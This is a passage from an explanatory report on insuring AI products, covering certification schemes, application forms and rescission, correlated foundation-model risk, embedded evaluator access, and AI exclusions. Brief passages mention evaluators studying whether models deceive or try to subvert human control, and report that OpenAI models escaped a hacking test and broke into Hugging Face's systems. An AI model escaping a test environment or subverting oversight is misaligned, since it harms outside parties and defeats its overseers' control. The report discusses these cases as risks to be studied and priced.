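| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | None published, though AIUC tests the agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | None |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, because it is guidance with no certificate | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI | Policies, procedures and records | None in the audit controls |

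ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to handle AI. A company could keep careful records of a chatbot that gets 70% of its answers right, explain why it accepts that figure and still meet the standard. Certification to the standard is better evidence that the company would notice a drop in the chatbot's accuracy than that the chatbot is accurate today.

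The ISO system separates roles more clearly, though. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, makes the body that grants a certificate responsible for its own decision. An outside organization such as NABCB checks that body's work. With AIUC-1, the auditors report to AIUC, which decides whether to grant the certificate and also accredits the auditors.

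NIST's framework advises companies to measure and manage their AI risks, but they can't be certified against it directly. A seller that claims to follow it may have measured its agent thoroughly or hardly at all, so an insurer would have to ask for the measurements.

STAR for AI is an assurance program from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, and uses the group's list of AI controls. The group's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors checking a company's audit controls to verify that it has policies for each cloud environment and builds audit procedures into its development process. The matching control in the group's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* requires auditors to confirm that a company's procurement policies include audit requirements for vendors. The retailer and the chatbot's seller could satisfy these controls even if the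 chatbot invented refund policies.

The two programs also overlap in public listings. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) includes an AIUC-1 entry for Alpharun, which sells AI sales coaching. The registry entry isn't evidence of a second test, though a buyer who found the certificate in both places might count it as two endorsements.

### Does AIUC lose money when it certifies a bad agent?

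AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an assessment by a cybersecurity executive, compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which charge the businesses they rate. Those fees helped push ratings too high before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC seems to see the comparison with rating agencies as a selling point, since TBPN Digest describes the standard as modeled partly on Moody's ratings.

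AIUC's founders say the company has a reason to be strict because losses on the agents it certifies would hit it directly. An ordinary auditor doesn't have to pay when a product it approved harms someone. But a partner insurer issues AIUC's policies, according to *Why You Should Join*, so other companies probably bear most of each loss. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity, is a precedent for AIUC's approach.

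The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on the share of losses it bears. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earns $30,000 for certifying a seller and $15,000 in commission on the seller's insurance. It suspects that the agent has a 10% chance of causing a $2 million loss during the year, which is an expected loss of $200,000. If AIUC bears 5% of losses, approving the agent costs it $10,000 on average and earns it $45,000. If it bears 25%, approval costs it $50,000 on average, so it does better by refusing. It breaks even at 22.5%. Public accounts of the ElevenLabs policy don't give AIUC's actual share.

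AIUC could also lose future business. If a $2 million loss created a 20% chance that the insurer would end a partnership worth $3 million to AIUC, the expected cost of approving the agent would rise by $60,000. That would give AIUC a reason to refuse even if it bore none of the loss. The risk of losing business is probably the better reason to trust its tests, at least while it is small and depends on a few insurers. But rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and that didn't prevent lax ratings. AIUC collects its fees immediately, while a serious claim may take years to arrive, and by then the insurer may find it hard to tell whether the test was lax or the loss was bad luck.

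Even if AIUC bore a large share of the losses, it would have little reason to check performance claims that the insurance doesn't cover, such as the chatbot's average accuracy, because few ordinary mistakes lead to a liability claim.

In its filing, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but that disclosure didn't mention its insurance business. AIUC also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". AIUC's own tests could create this problem if many insurers relied on them, because all of those insurers could miss a flaw that one of them might have found if each had run its own tests.

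An insurer that uses the certificate can reduce these problems by reading the full test results and repeating a sample of the tests itself. It could also require AIUC to bear a larger share of the losses.

### How to read a certificate

The seller decides which agent to certify. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller can also choose the agent's boundaries. AIUC did suggest a definition to the Financial Stability Board for the board's glossary. The seller also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a common security report for software companies.

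AIUC matches the controls to what an agent can do, so the choice of boundaries affects how hard the test is. Suppose the chatbot's seller certifies a version that only answers questions about deliveries. That version can't issue refunds, so nobody needs to test whether an attacker can talk it into one. If the retailer then buys the version with refunds switched on, the certificate doesn't cover the feature most likely to lose money. The retailer would be wrong to rely on the certificate, even if the seller described the certified version accurately.

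Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A vague description such as "the agent" is a bad sign. Buyers should also look at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because a seller can meet some of those requirements with documents alone. Zeltser also suggests checking for ISO/IEC 42001, since it covers how the company manages AI.

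The audit's date matters as much as its scope. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and recommends asking for evidence from the most recent quarterly retest. If AIUC certified a chatbot in January and the seller switched it to a new foundation model in August, an insurer quoting a price in November needs a test of the new version. AIUC's filing lists a change of model among the events that should prompt a new assessment.

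## Application forms and the penalty for false answers

A company whose AI product has never been audited may still have insurance that pays when the product causes a loss. Trout and colleagues say that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under silent coverage, meaning cyber, professional and general liability policies that never mention AI. Insurers usually sell these policies based on a signed application form. If an answer on the form is false, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy from its start, which is called rescission.

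### What insurers ask

The US cyber insurer At-Bay revised its forms in June 2026. Its *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), for companies that sell technology, has 38 questions, and its *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has 31. None of the questions on either form mentions AI. The seller of the retailer's refund chatbot would tick "software", describe its business in a text box and then answer detailed questions about backups, email filters and multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, on top of a password.

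These controls help against hackers but do little about wrong answers. MFA, for example, would probably not stop a chatbot from inventing a refund policy. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them, no standard cyber control would have helped, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that result, and public reports may miss hacks that victims kept quiet.

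Some insurers ask applicants about AI. In its *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Application* (2025), Philadelphia Insurance Companies asks what share of revenue comes from AI software and services, and whether the applicant uses generative AI to produce original content. It also asks whether, in the past five years, any customer withheld payment or requested a refund because the product didn't meet the customer's expectations or the applicant's own warranty. This last question is the most relevant to performance claims, though it doesn't mention AI. A chatbot seller would have to disclose, for example, that three retailers had demanded refunds because the chatbot was only 90% accurate.

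The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, an online form that doesn't identify the insurer, has a section of yes-or-no questions about AI. One is whether the company develops its own models, fine-tunes other people's or relies on models hosted by third parties. Nearly every AI company would answer yes, so the answer is almost useless. Other questions cover web scraping and whether customers can retrain or modify the models.

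Insurers also question companies that only use AI. A law firm owner told the Law Society Gazette that the renewal form for the firm's professional indemnity insurance had a surprising number of questions about AI, covering policies, risk plans and what staff were doing with it. The owner added, "I'm not sure I had all the right answers."

Insurers have long asked about applicants' contracts. Chubb's *Technology E&O, Cyber and Privacy Insurance Short Form Application* (2016) and At-Bay's 2026 technology form both ask whether the applicant's contracts disclaim warranties and limit liability to the cost of the product. Underwriters presumably prefer these clauses because they reduce what the applicant can owe. They may therefore see a seller that guarantees its "95% accurate" claim as a worse risk than one that guarantees nothing.

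### Which answers an insurer could check

| Question | Asked by | How the insurer could check |
|---|---|---|
| What share of revenue comes from AI? | Philadelphia Insurance Companies | Accounts, once both sides agree on what counts as AI |
| Have customers sought refunds over poor performance? | Philadelphia Insurance Companies | Billing records and calls to customers |
| Does the company rely on third-party models? | *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application* | Supplier contracts and invoices |
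| Can customers retrain or modify the models? | *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application* | Trying the product |
| Does the company scrape data from the web? | *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application* | Only from the company's own records, if it kept them |
| Does it use generative AI in original content? | Philadelphia Insurance Companies | Hardly at all, since staff can use it without leaving a record |
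| Does it know of anything that could lead to a claim? | At-Bay | Mostly from internal messages, after a claim |

The first four answers describe the business, and an outsider can find evidence to check them. The last three depend on what people inside the company did or knew, and are the riskiest for an insurer to accept without checking.

Neither At-Bay nor Philadelphia asks for an accuracy figure or a failure rate, but At-Bay treats every written statement or document that the applicant supplies as part of the application. If the chatbot's seller attaches a brochure with the words "95% accurate", the figure becomes a representation, a statement of fact on which the insurer relies.

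Vague questions cause trouble for both applicants and insurers. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, written from the applicant's point of view, says that Philadelphia's form doesn't meaningfully define "AI" or "generative AI". A company may also not know whether to count AI inside its suppliers' products. An insurer that asks an ambiguous question gets a poor answer and a weak case for rescission, because US courts generally read such questions in the applicant's favor. The article advises applicants to agree on a definition with the insurer, date their answers and admit what they couldn't find out from suppliers. These steps protect honest applicants and would also make a false answer easier to prove.

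Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to develop standard forms, and they want underwriters to ask about an AI system's safeguards and how the company governs it. Travelers' *CyberRisk Applications and Forms* lists a separate supplement for multi-factor authentication, and an AI supplement could work the same way. "Does a person approve every refund above $200?" is a better question than "Do you use AI?" because the insurer can check the answer against the payment software's settings and logs.

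### The duty to tell the insurer the truth

In the United States, the consequences of a false answer depend on state law. The usual test is whether the answer was material, meaning the truth would have changed the insurer's decision to offer the policy or its terms. In Illinois, a false statement in an application can void a policy if the applicant intended to deceive or if the statement materially affected the insurer's acceptance of the risk, so even an honest mistake can be enough. New York defines materiality more narrowly, and the insurer must show that it would have refused to make that contract if it had known the truth.

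An insurer that rescinds a policy treats it as though it never existed. The insurer normally returns the premium and pays no claims, often including claims unrelated to the false answer.

The wording of the form can make the penalty for false answers harsher. An officer who signs At-Bay's technology application declares that the answers are true to the best of the company's knowledge "after reasonable inquiry". Yet a later clause makes any misrepresentation grounds for rescinding the policy, with no exception for honest mistakes. A court may not enforce that clause over a trivial misstatement, but a seller that honestly believed the results of a flawed accuracy test could still lose its policy.

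Whether a false accuracy figure is material depends on the policy. An insurer that guarantees the chatbot's accuracy would have charged more if it had known the true figure was 90%. A liability insurer might have charged the same, because few ordinary mistakes lead to lawsuits. It could therefore struggle to rescind the policy over the brochure, but would have a better case over a false statement about the chatbot's safeguards.

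The UK's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make a "fair presentation" of the risk. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. This applies even if the form doesn't raise the subject, so a seller that knew its chatbot gave dangerous allergy advice would have to tell the insurer. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Proposal Form*, written for Singapore, describes a similar duty and tells applicants to disclose a matter if they are unsure whether it is material.

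The UK remedies depend on how the applicant came to mislead the insurer and what the insurer would otherwise have done. If the applicant acted deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy from its start, refuse every claim and keep the premium. If the mistake was innocent or careless, there are three possibilities:

- The insurer would have refused the business. It can cancel the policy but must return the premium.
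- It would have added a term, such as an exclusion. The policy applies as if it had contained that term.
- It would have charged more. It can reduce each claim to the share of the proper premium that the applicant paid.

Suppose the seller carelessly overstates the chatbot's accuracy and pays $20,000 for a policy that should have cost $30,000. On a $3 million claim, a UK insurer would owe two-thirds, or $2 million. In a US state that allows rescission for honest mistakes, the insurer might owe nothing.

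A control described on a form can also become an insurance warranty, meaning a condition the policyholder must keep. Chubb advises buyers to ask whether the controls an underwriter expects will be warranties. The UK Act prevents an insurer from turning every answer into a warranty merely by calling the form the "basis of the contract". That phrase appears in both At-Bay's and Chubb's US forms.

For directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers executives against claims over how they run a company, public statements may matter more than answers on a form. D&O policies for public companies often count regulatory filings as part of the application. Chubb recommends auditing public statements to reduce allegations of "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. If a company states in its annual report that its agent automates 70% of inquiries when the real figure is 30%,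 investors may sue and the insurer may cite the statement as a reason not to pay. Many D&O policies preserve coverage for directors who didn't know the statement was false.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

The best-known recent dispute over a false security answer involved International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. *Cyber Insurance, Rescission, and Damages Exposure* (Dedman, 2023) describes the court filings. ICS applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. It disclosed a ransomware attack from December 2020 and said it had improved its security since. Its president also signed a statement that the company required MFA for web-based email, all remote access to its network and administrators' access to its servers. Travelers had described these controls as the minimum for a policy. On April 4, Travelers issued ICS a policy with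 a $1 million limit for a premium of $22,193.

Another ransomware attack hit ICS on May 25, 51 days later. While investigating the claim, Travelers found that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall, not the servers the attackers had targeted. Travelers denied the claim, according to Reed Smith (2022), and sued on July 6 to rescind the policy, arguing that it wouldn't have insured ICS if it had known the truth.

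Seven weeks later, ICS gave in and joined its insurer in asking the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, with each side paying its own legal costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The order left ICS with no coverage under the policy, including for the ransomware attack.

Because ICS agreed to the outcome, no judge decided whether its answers were false or material, or whether it had lied or misunderstood the questions. The case therefore doesn't bind other courts. Travelers had some warning before it issued the policy. On the main application, ICS answered "N/A" when asked whether it required MFA for remote access, but its president signed a statement saying it did. An underwriter who compared the two documents could have asked which was right.

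An AI version of this case would probably involve a safeguard. Suppose the chatbot's seller states that a person approves every refund above $200. After a $2 million fraud, the payment logs show that someone had switched off the approval step before the seller applied. The seller's statement would be about as clearly false as a claim to use MFA when it was missing. An accuracy claim is harder to disprove, because the seller may be able to produce a test in which the chatbot did score 95%. Law360's article warns that a wrong answer about AI could lead an insurer to deny a claim or rescind a policy, but it doesn't cite a case in which that happened.

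### When it pays to overstate

Suppose a seller can save $50,000 in premium by overstating how safe its product is. There is a 1% chance of a $10 million claim during the year and, if the claim comes, a 50% chance that the insurer discovers the falsehood and rescinds the policy. The expected cost of overstating is 1% × 50% × $10 million, or $50,000, so on average the seller neither gains nor loses. The table changes one number at a time.

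| Change | Expected cost of overstating | Seller's average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| Premium saving is $20,000 | $50,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| Premium saving is $100,000 | $50,000 | Gains $50,000 |
| Chance of a claim is 0.2% | $10,000 | Gains $40,000 |
| Chance of a claim is 3% | $150,000 | Loses $100,000 |
| Chance of discovery is 10% | $10,000 | Gains $40,000 |
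| Chance of discovery is 90% | $90,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| Coverage at stake is $2 million | $10,000 | Gains $40,000 |
| Coverage at stake is $25 million | $125,000 | Loses $75,000 |

The premium saving depends on the risk. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is p × L, where p is the true probability of an insurance claim and L is the coverage. A seller that persuades the insurer that the probability is only c pays c × L and saves (p − c) × L. If the insurer discovers the falsehood with probability q and then refuses the claim, the seller's expected loss is p × q × L. The seller therefore gains by overstating performance if q is less than 1 − c/p.

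In the first example, the seller makes a 1% risk look like 0.5%, so the insurer has to catch more than half of such false answers to deter them. If a seller makes a 25% risk look like 5%, the insurer has to catch more than 80%. In the earlier performance guarantee, the fair premium was $2,400 for a chatbot with 95% accuracy and $54,600 for one with 93%. A seller that knows its chatbot is 93% accurate gains by claiming 95% unless the insurer catches the false claim more than about 95% of the time and then cancels every payment. A two-point exaggeration is hard to catch that reliably, so rescission is a poor substitute for testing the chatbot before selling the policy.

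Rescission is also a weak threat to a company that the insurer would have rejected. If the company lies and gets caught, it has no coverage, just as if it had answered honestly, and it may get its premium back. Suppose it pays ICS's premium of $22,193 for $1 million of coverage, has a 5% chance of a claim for the full amount, and would escape discovery half the time. The policy is worth $25,000 to it on average, slightly more than the premium.

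As with warranties, the threat is weaker for a company with few assets. If the seller in the first example is a startup worth $1 million, the expected cost to its owners is only $5,000, and the people it harmed bear most of the rest.

The UK's proportionate remedy is fairer to careless applicants but gives them less reason to check their figures. Suppose a careless answer lets the seller pay $50,000 for a policy that should cost $100,000. If the insurer discovers the error, the seller loses half of the $10 million claim rather than all of it. The expected cost of discovery falls to $25,000, so after saving $50,000 on the premium, the seller is $25,000 better off on average.

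These calculations leave out some good reasons to be honest. Companies buy insurance because they fear a huge loss more than a slightly higher premium, so most wouldn't take a gamble that merely breaks even. Deliberate lies can also be crimes. In New York, the civil penalty for a fraudulent application can reach $5,000 plus the stated value of the claim, according to the notice on At-Bay's form. Dedman points out that rescission can leave directors and officers without coverage for claims against them personally, which may matter more to the person signing the form than the company's average gain. But none of this does much to stop a seller from making a false claim if it sincerely believes the results of a bad test.

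### Insurance for buyers of AI companies

An investor who buys the chatbot's seller outright also relies on what the seller says. Representations and warranties insurance, known in the UK as warranty and indemnity insurance, pays when statements in the purchase agreement are false. The buyer usually takes out the policy. Coverage is often about 10% of the purchase price, and the buyer's deductible is typically 1% of the price or less.

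The underwriter of such a policy has little time to investigate the company, so it relies mainly on the buyer's due diligence. It reads the reports by the buyer's lawyers, accountants and technical advisers, then questions them on a call. It normally excludes problems the buyer already knows about and subjects nobody examined properly. Members of the buyer's team also sign a statement that they know of no false representation.

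Suppose the buyer pays $50 million for the company and has insurance that covers up to $5 million of losses beyond the first $500,000. The purchase agreement states that the chatbot automated 70% of inquiries last year, but the true figure was 30%, and the company was worth only $40 million. The insurer would pay $5 million of the buyer's $10 million loss. If the automation claim appeared only in a sales presentation, the insurer would probably pay nothing. It also would not normally cover a forecast that the chatbot will automate 70% next year.

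Representations about AI cover the right to use training data, ownership of the software and compliance with the law more often than accuracy. An underwriter will want to know who checked where the training data came from, and may exclude that subject from coverage if the buyer's lawyers accepted the seller's word. A buyer that wants coverage for an accuracy figure in the agreement should have a technical adviser test the product and explain how the test was done.

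This insurance can weaken the seller's reason to be careful. An uninsured buyer might hold back $5 million of the price to cover false representations. If the buyer is insured, the seller may receive nearly all the money at once, and the insurer can usually recover from the seller only in cases of fraud. The buyer still has a strong reason to investigate because its coverage is much smaller than the price. If its adviser finds before the sale that the chatbot automates only 30% of inquiries, the insurer will exclude the problem, but the buyer can ask for $10 million off the price.

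## Shared models, restricted access and exclusions

An insurer can test the retailer's refund chatbot and compare the seller's application form with its logs, but it usually can't examine the foundation model that writes the chatbot's answers. The seller can't either, because it rents the model. It can send questions and read the replies, but it can't inspect the training data or see how the supplier tested the latest version.

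In October 2024, AXA XL added generative AI coverage to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for companies that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can check the training data and testing much more easily when the policyholder controls the model.

Trout and colleagues report that three foundation model providers account for over 80% of deployments. A flaw that nobody outside the provider can see may therefore be present in thousands of insured products. If it makes many of them fail at about the same time, the insurer suffers a correlated loss.

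### One failure, a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim during the year. It expects ten claims costing $1 million in total, so it collects $1,000 per policy to cover them. If the insured products fail independently, the number of claims will stay fairly close to ten.

Now suppose all 1,000 products run on the same model, and the only risk is a flaw in that model with a 1% chance of surfacing during the year. Each policy still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the insurer's average payout is still $1 million. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $100 million.

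| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of more than 20 claims | 0.15% | 1% |
| Bad year the insurer prepares for | $2 million | $100 million |
| Capital needed beyond the premiums | $1 million | $99 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per policy, at 8% | $80 | $7,920 |

Before expenses, the policy should cost $1,080 in the first case and $8,920 in the second. Selling more policies makes the second case worse, because 2,000 policies on the same model would cost the insurer $200 million in the bad year.

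Spreading the policies over several models reduces the loss from any one failure. If the insurer divides them equally among three models that fail independently, one failure costs about $33 million instead of $100 million, although the chance of at least one failure rises to about 3% a year. The insurer can't spread them much more widely while three providers supply most of the market. Reinsurance doesn't remove the problem either, because a reinsurer may hold shares of many insurers' policies on the same model.

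A test of one chatbot can't show which column of the table applies to the insurer, since the chatbot has a 1% chance of a claim in both. The insurer would have to put the same questions to many of the products it covers and see whether they fail on the same ones.

Real portfolios lie between the two cases. Products that share a model have different instructions, data and filters, so a flaw that makes the model misread allergy labels could hurt food retailers without affecting a coding agent. Outages come closer to making all the products fail together. According to Rosanes, industry estimates put the losses from a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider at $5 billion to $15 billion. Customers notice an outage immediately, but a model could give wrong answers for weeks before anyone connected the complaints.

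CSIS compares this kind of risk to terrorism and nuclear accidents, where governments agreed to pay the largest losses because private insurers wouldn't. It recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI. If the government paid everything above $20 million in the example, the insurer would need $19 million of capital instead of $99 million. The insurer would also have less reason to investigate whether a flaw could cost $100 million or only $20 million. CSIS acknowledges that an AI catastrophe would be harder for a government to certify than a nuclear one, because the locations of reactors are known.

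### Gallagher Re's objections to benchmarks

Insurers could try to judge the shared model from its published benchmark scores. In June 2026, Gallagher Re argued against this in a paper called *Anthropic's Fourth Way*. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists its five objections:

- Benchmarks measure performance rather than behavior. A model with a high score can still invent facts, make inconsistent decisions or misread instructions.
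- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable in use.
- Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike, which concentrates an insurer's risk.
- Current methods don't measure whether many policyholders' products could fail at once.
- Users can enter an effectively infinite variety of inputs, and fixed safeguards can't cover them all.

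The fourth objection matters most for an insurer's solvency, because it accounts for the difference between needing $1 million and $99 million of capital. The third is plausible, but two models with similar scores don't necessarily fail on the same questions. The fifth applies mainly to rare failures and attacks, since a random sample of conversations can still measure average accuracy.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the maximum. Gallagher Re cited Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 95% on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored about 98% on a programming test. The retailer's insurer would learn almost nothing about refund disputes from a score one point higher on either test.

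Gallagher Re wants evaluators to use realistic inputs and attacks, and to repeat the tests as models change. They would measure how often a model invents answers, how consistent its decisions are, and whether failures could coincide across deployments, according to Global Reinsurance. The paper cites progress at the research group Epoch AI and at Artificial Analysis, whose Omniscience Index scores hallucination as well as correctness. Running another Artificial Analysis index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is expensive for one policy, but spread across 1,000 policies on the same model it comes to about $5 each. Insurers could save a lot by sharing tests of the foundation model, though each would prefer that a competitor pay for them.

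Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re describes restricted distribution as a new, fourth way of releasing AI models, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary release. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted partners because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re maintains that insurers need wider independent access (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Pocock concluded that a model nobody can independently evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced".

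Insurers can check many AI products without seeing inside the model. For example, an insurer can test a finished chatbot and price a guarantee of its average accuracy. Restricted release of a model also matters little for a chatbot whose seller can't get that model.

A restricted model matters more as a weapon, because criminals with similar tools could attack policyholders that use no AI. Gallagher Re compares the situation with 2017, when leaked US government hacking tools preceded the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. It cites data in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly 10 hours in 2026. But the UK institute found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, performed about as well as Mythos on the same hacking tests, so insurers could have learned a good deal about the danger from the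 public model.

### What outside evaluators can now see

Evaluators have gained more access since Gallagher Re's paper. In June, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report.

In October, Anthropic announced a much more open arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR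 can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according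 to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

These reports don't give an insurer the chatbot's failure rate, because the evaluators are studying other questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation of whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. In its November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the pace at which the company's models were improving had roughly doubled, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For an insurer, the faster pace is mainly a reason to expect test results to go out of date sooner.

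Transluce's findings may be more useful. AIUC-1 relies partly on model developers' own tests, and an independent review of OpenAI's tests would help an insurer decide how far to trust those tests. The ban on publishing about internal models matters less to insurers than to safety researchers, since insured products run on released models. But an insurer estimating correlated loss would want to know how many businesses use each version of a model, how the supplier introduces updates and how quickly it can reverse a bad one. None of the subjects announced for the OpenAI pilot covers all of that.

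Redactions could also leave an insurer with a conclusion it can't check. METR said Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. When a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report, Anthropic's Pip White (2026) refused on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy. Insurers, which already handle their customers' secrets, could ask for one too. But the chatbot's insurer has little leverage because its contract is with the chatbot's seller, not with Anthropic. An insurer or reinsurer that covered Anthropic itself would have more.

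The reports may also be hard to compare. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### What the exclusions remove

Insurers that can't assess AI risk can exclude it. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent coverage accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, so exclusions could remove much of it. *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced.

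The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026. They define generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The retailer's chatbot fits this definition. The table applies these exclusions to two claims, based on their description in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). It also includes a broader exclusion proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley.

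| Exclusion | What it removes | The chatbot tells a shopper with a nut allergy that a cake is safe | The chatbot falsely calls a supplier a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) | Removes coverage | Removes coverage |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Leaves coverage in place | Removes coverage |
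| ISO form CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate coverage for products and completed work | Removes coverage | No effect |
| W.R. Berkley's wording | Any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI | Removes coverage | Removes coverage |

The ISO forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and lawyers will probably argue over how close the connection has to be. If an employee gives the shopper bad advice after reading a summary the chatbot wrote, the insurer might say the injury arose out of AI. Berkley's wording goes further because it includes the word "alleged". As CSIS points out, the person suing only has to claim that AI was involved, so a company that doesn't use AI could lose its coverage.

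The ISO forms make little difference to a claim like "95% accurate". General liability insurance normally doesn't pay for purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have covered the retailer's $150,000 shortfall anyway. Exclusions in E&O policies matter more for faulty work, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through both kinds of policy.

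It is harder to say how many businesses have lost coverage, because the figures CSIS gives count filings rather than policies. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, and says more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. AIG, for example, obtained the option to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon. In July, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

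CSIS also relies on a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". That count exaggerates how much coverage insurers have withdrawn, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Employment insurance, for example, was never meant to pay for patent infringement, so many of the excluded combinations were probably never covered.

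### Proving that the model was at fault

An insurer could keep covering the chatbot and exclude only losses that start with the foundation model. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now. In the example of 1,000 policies, the exclusion would remove from coverage the shared failure that requires $99 million of capital. But they warn that insurers can't enforce the exclusion without suitable logs, because an insurer would have to show where the failure began.

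Even good logs may not show what caused a failure. Suppose the chatbot's seller shortens its instructions on March 2 and the supplier updates the model on March 3. The share of allergy questions that the chatbot gets wrong rises from 1% to 8%, and a shopper gets hurt. To find the cause, an investigator asks the same questions using all four combinations of the old and new instructions with the old and new models.

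| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 1% wrong | 1% wrong |
| New instructions | 1% wrong | 8% wrong |

When two changes cause a loss only in combination, an exclusion for losses "arising out of" a model failure might apply, but one for losses caused solely by the model would not. The supplier could also argue that its model didn't fail, since it never promised correct answers. If the supplier has retired the old model, nobody can run the tests that require it. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it may have to pay for losses it thought it had excluded.

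The supplier may also hold the best evidence and have no duty to share it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide one by the time CSIS wrote its paper.

If the exclusion holds and a faulty model update leads to $3 million in claims from shoppers, the insurer will pay nothing and the chatbot's seller can recover at most $40,000 from the supplier.

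### Whether exclusions lead to more checking

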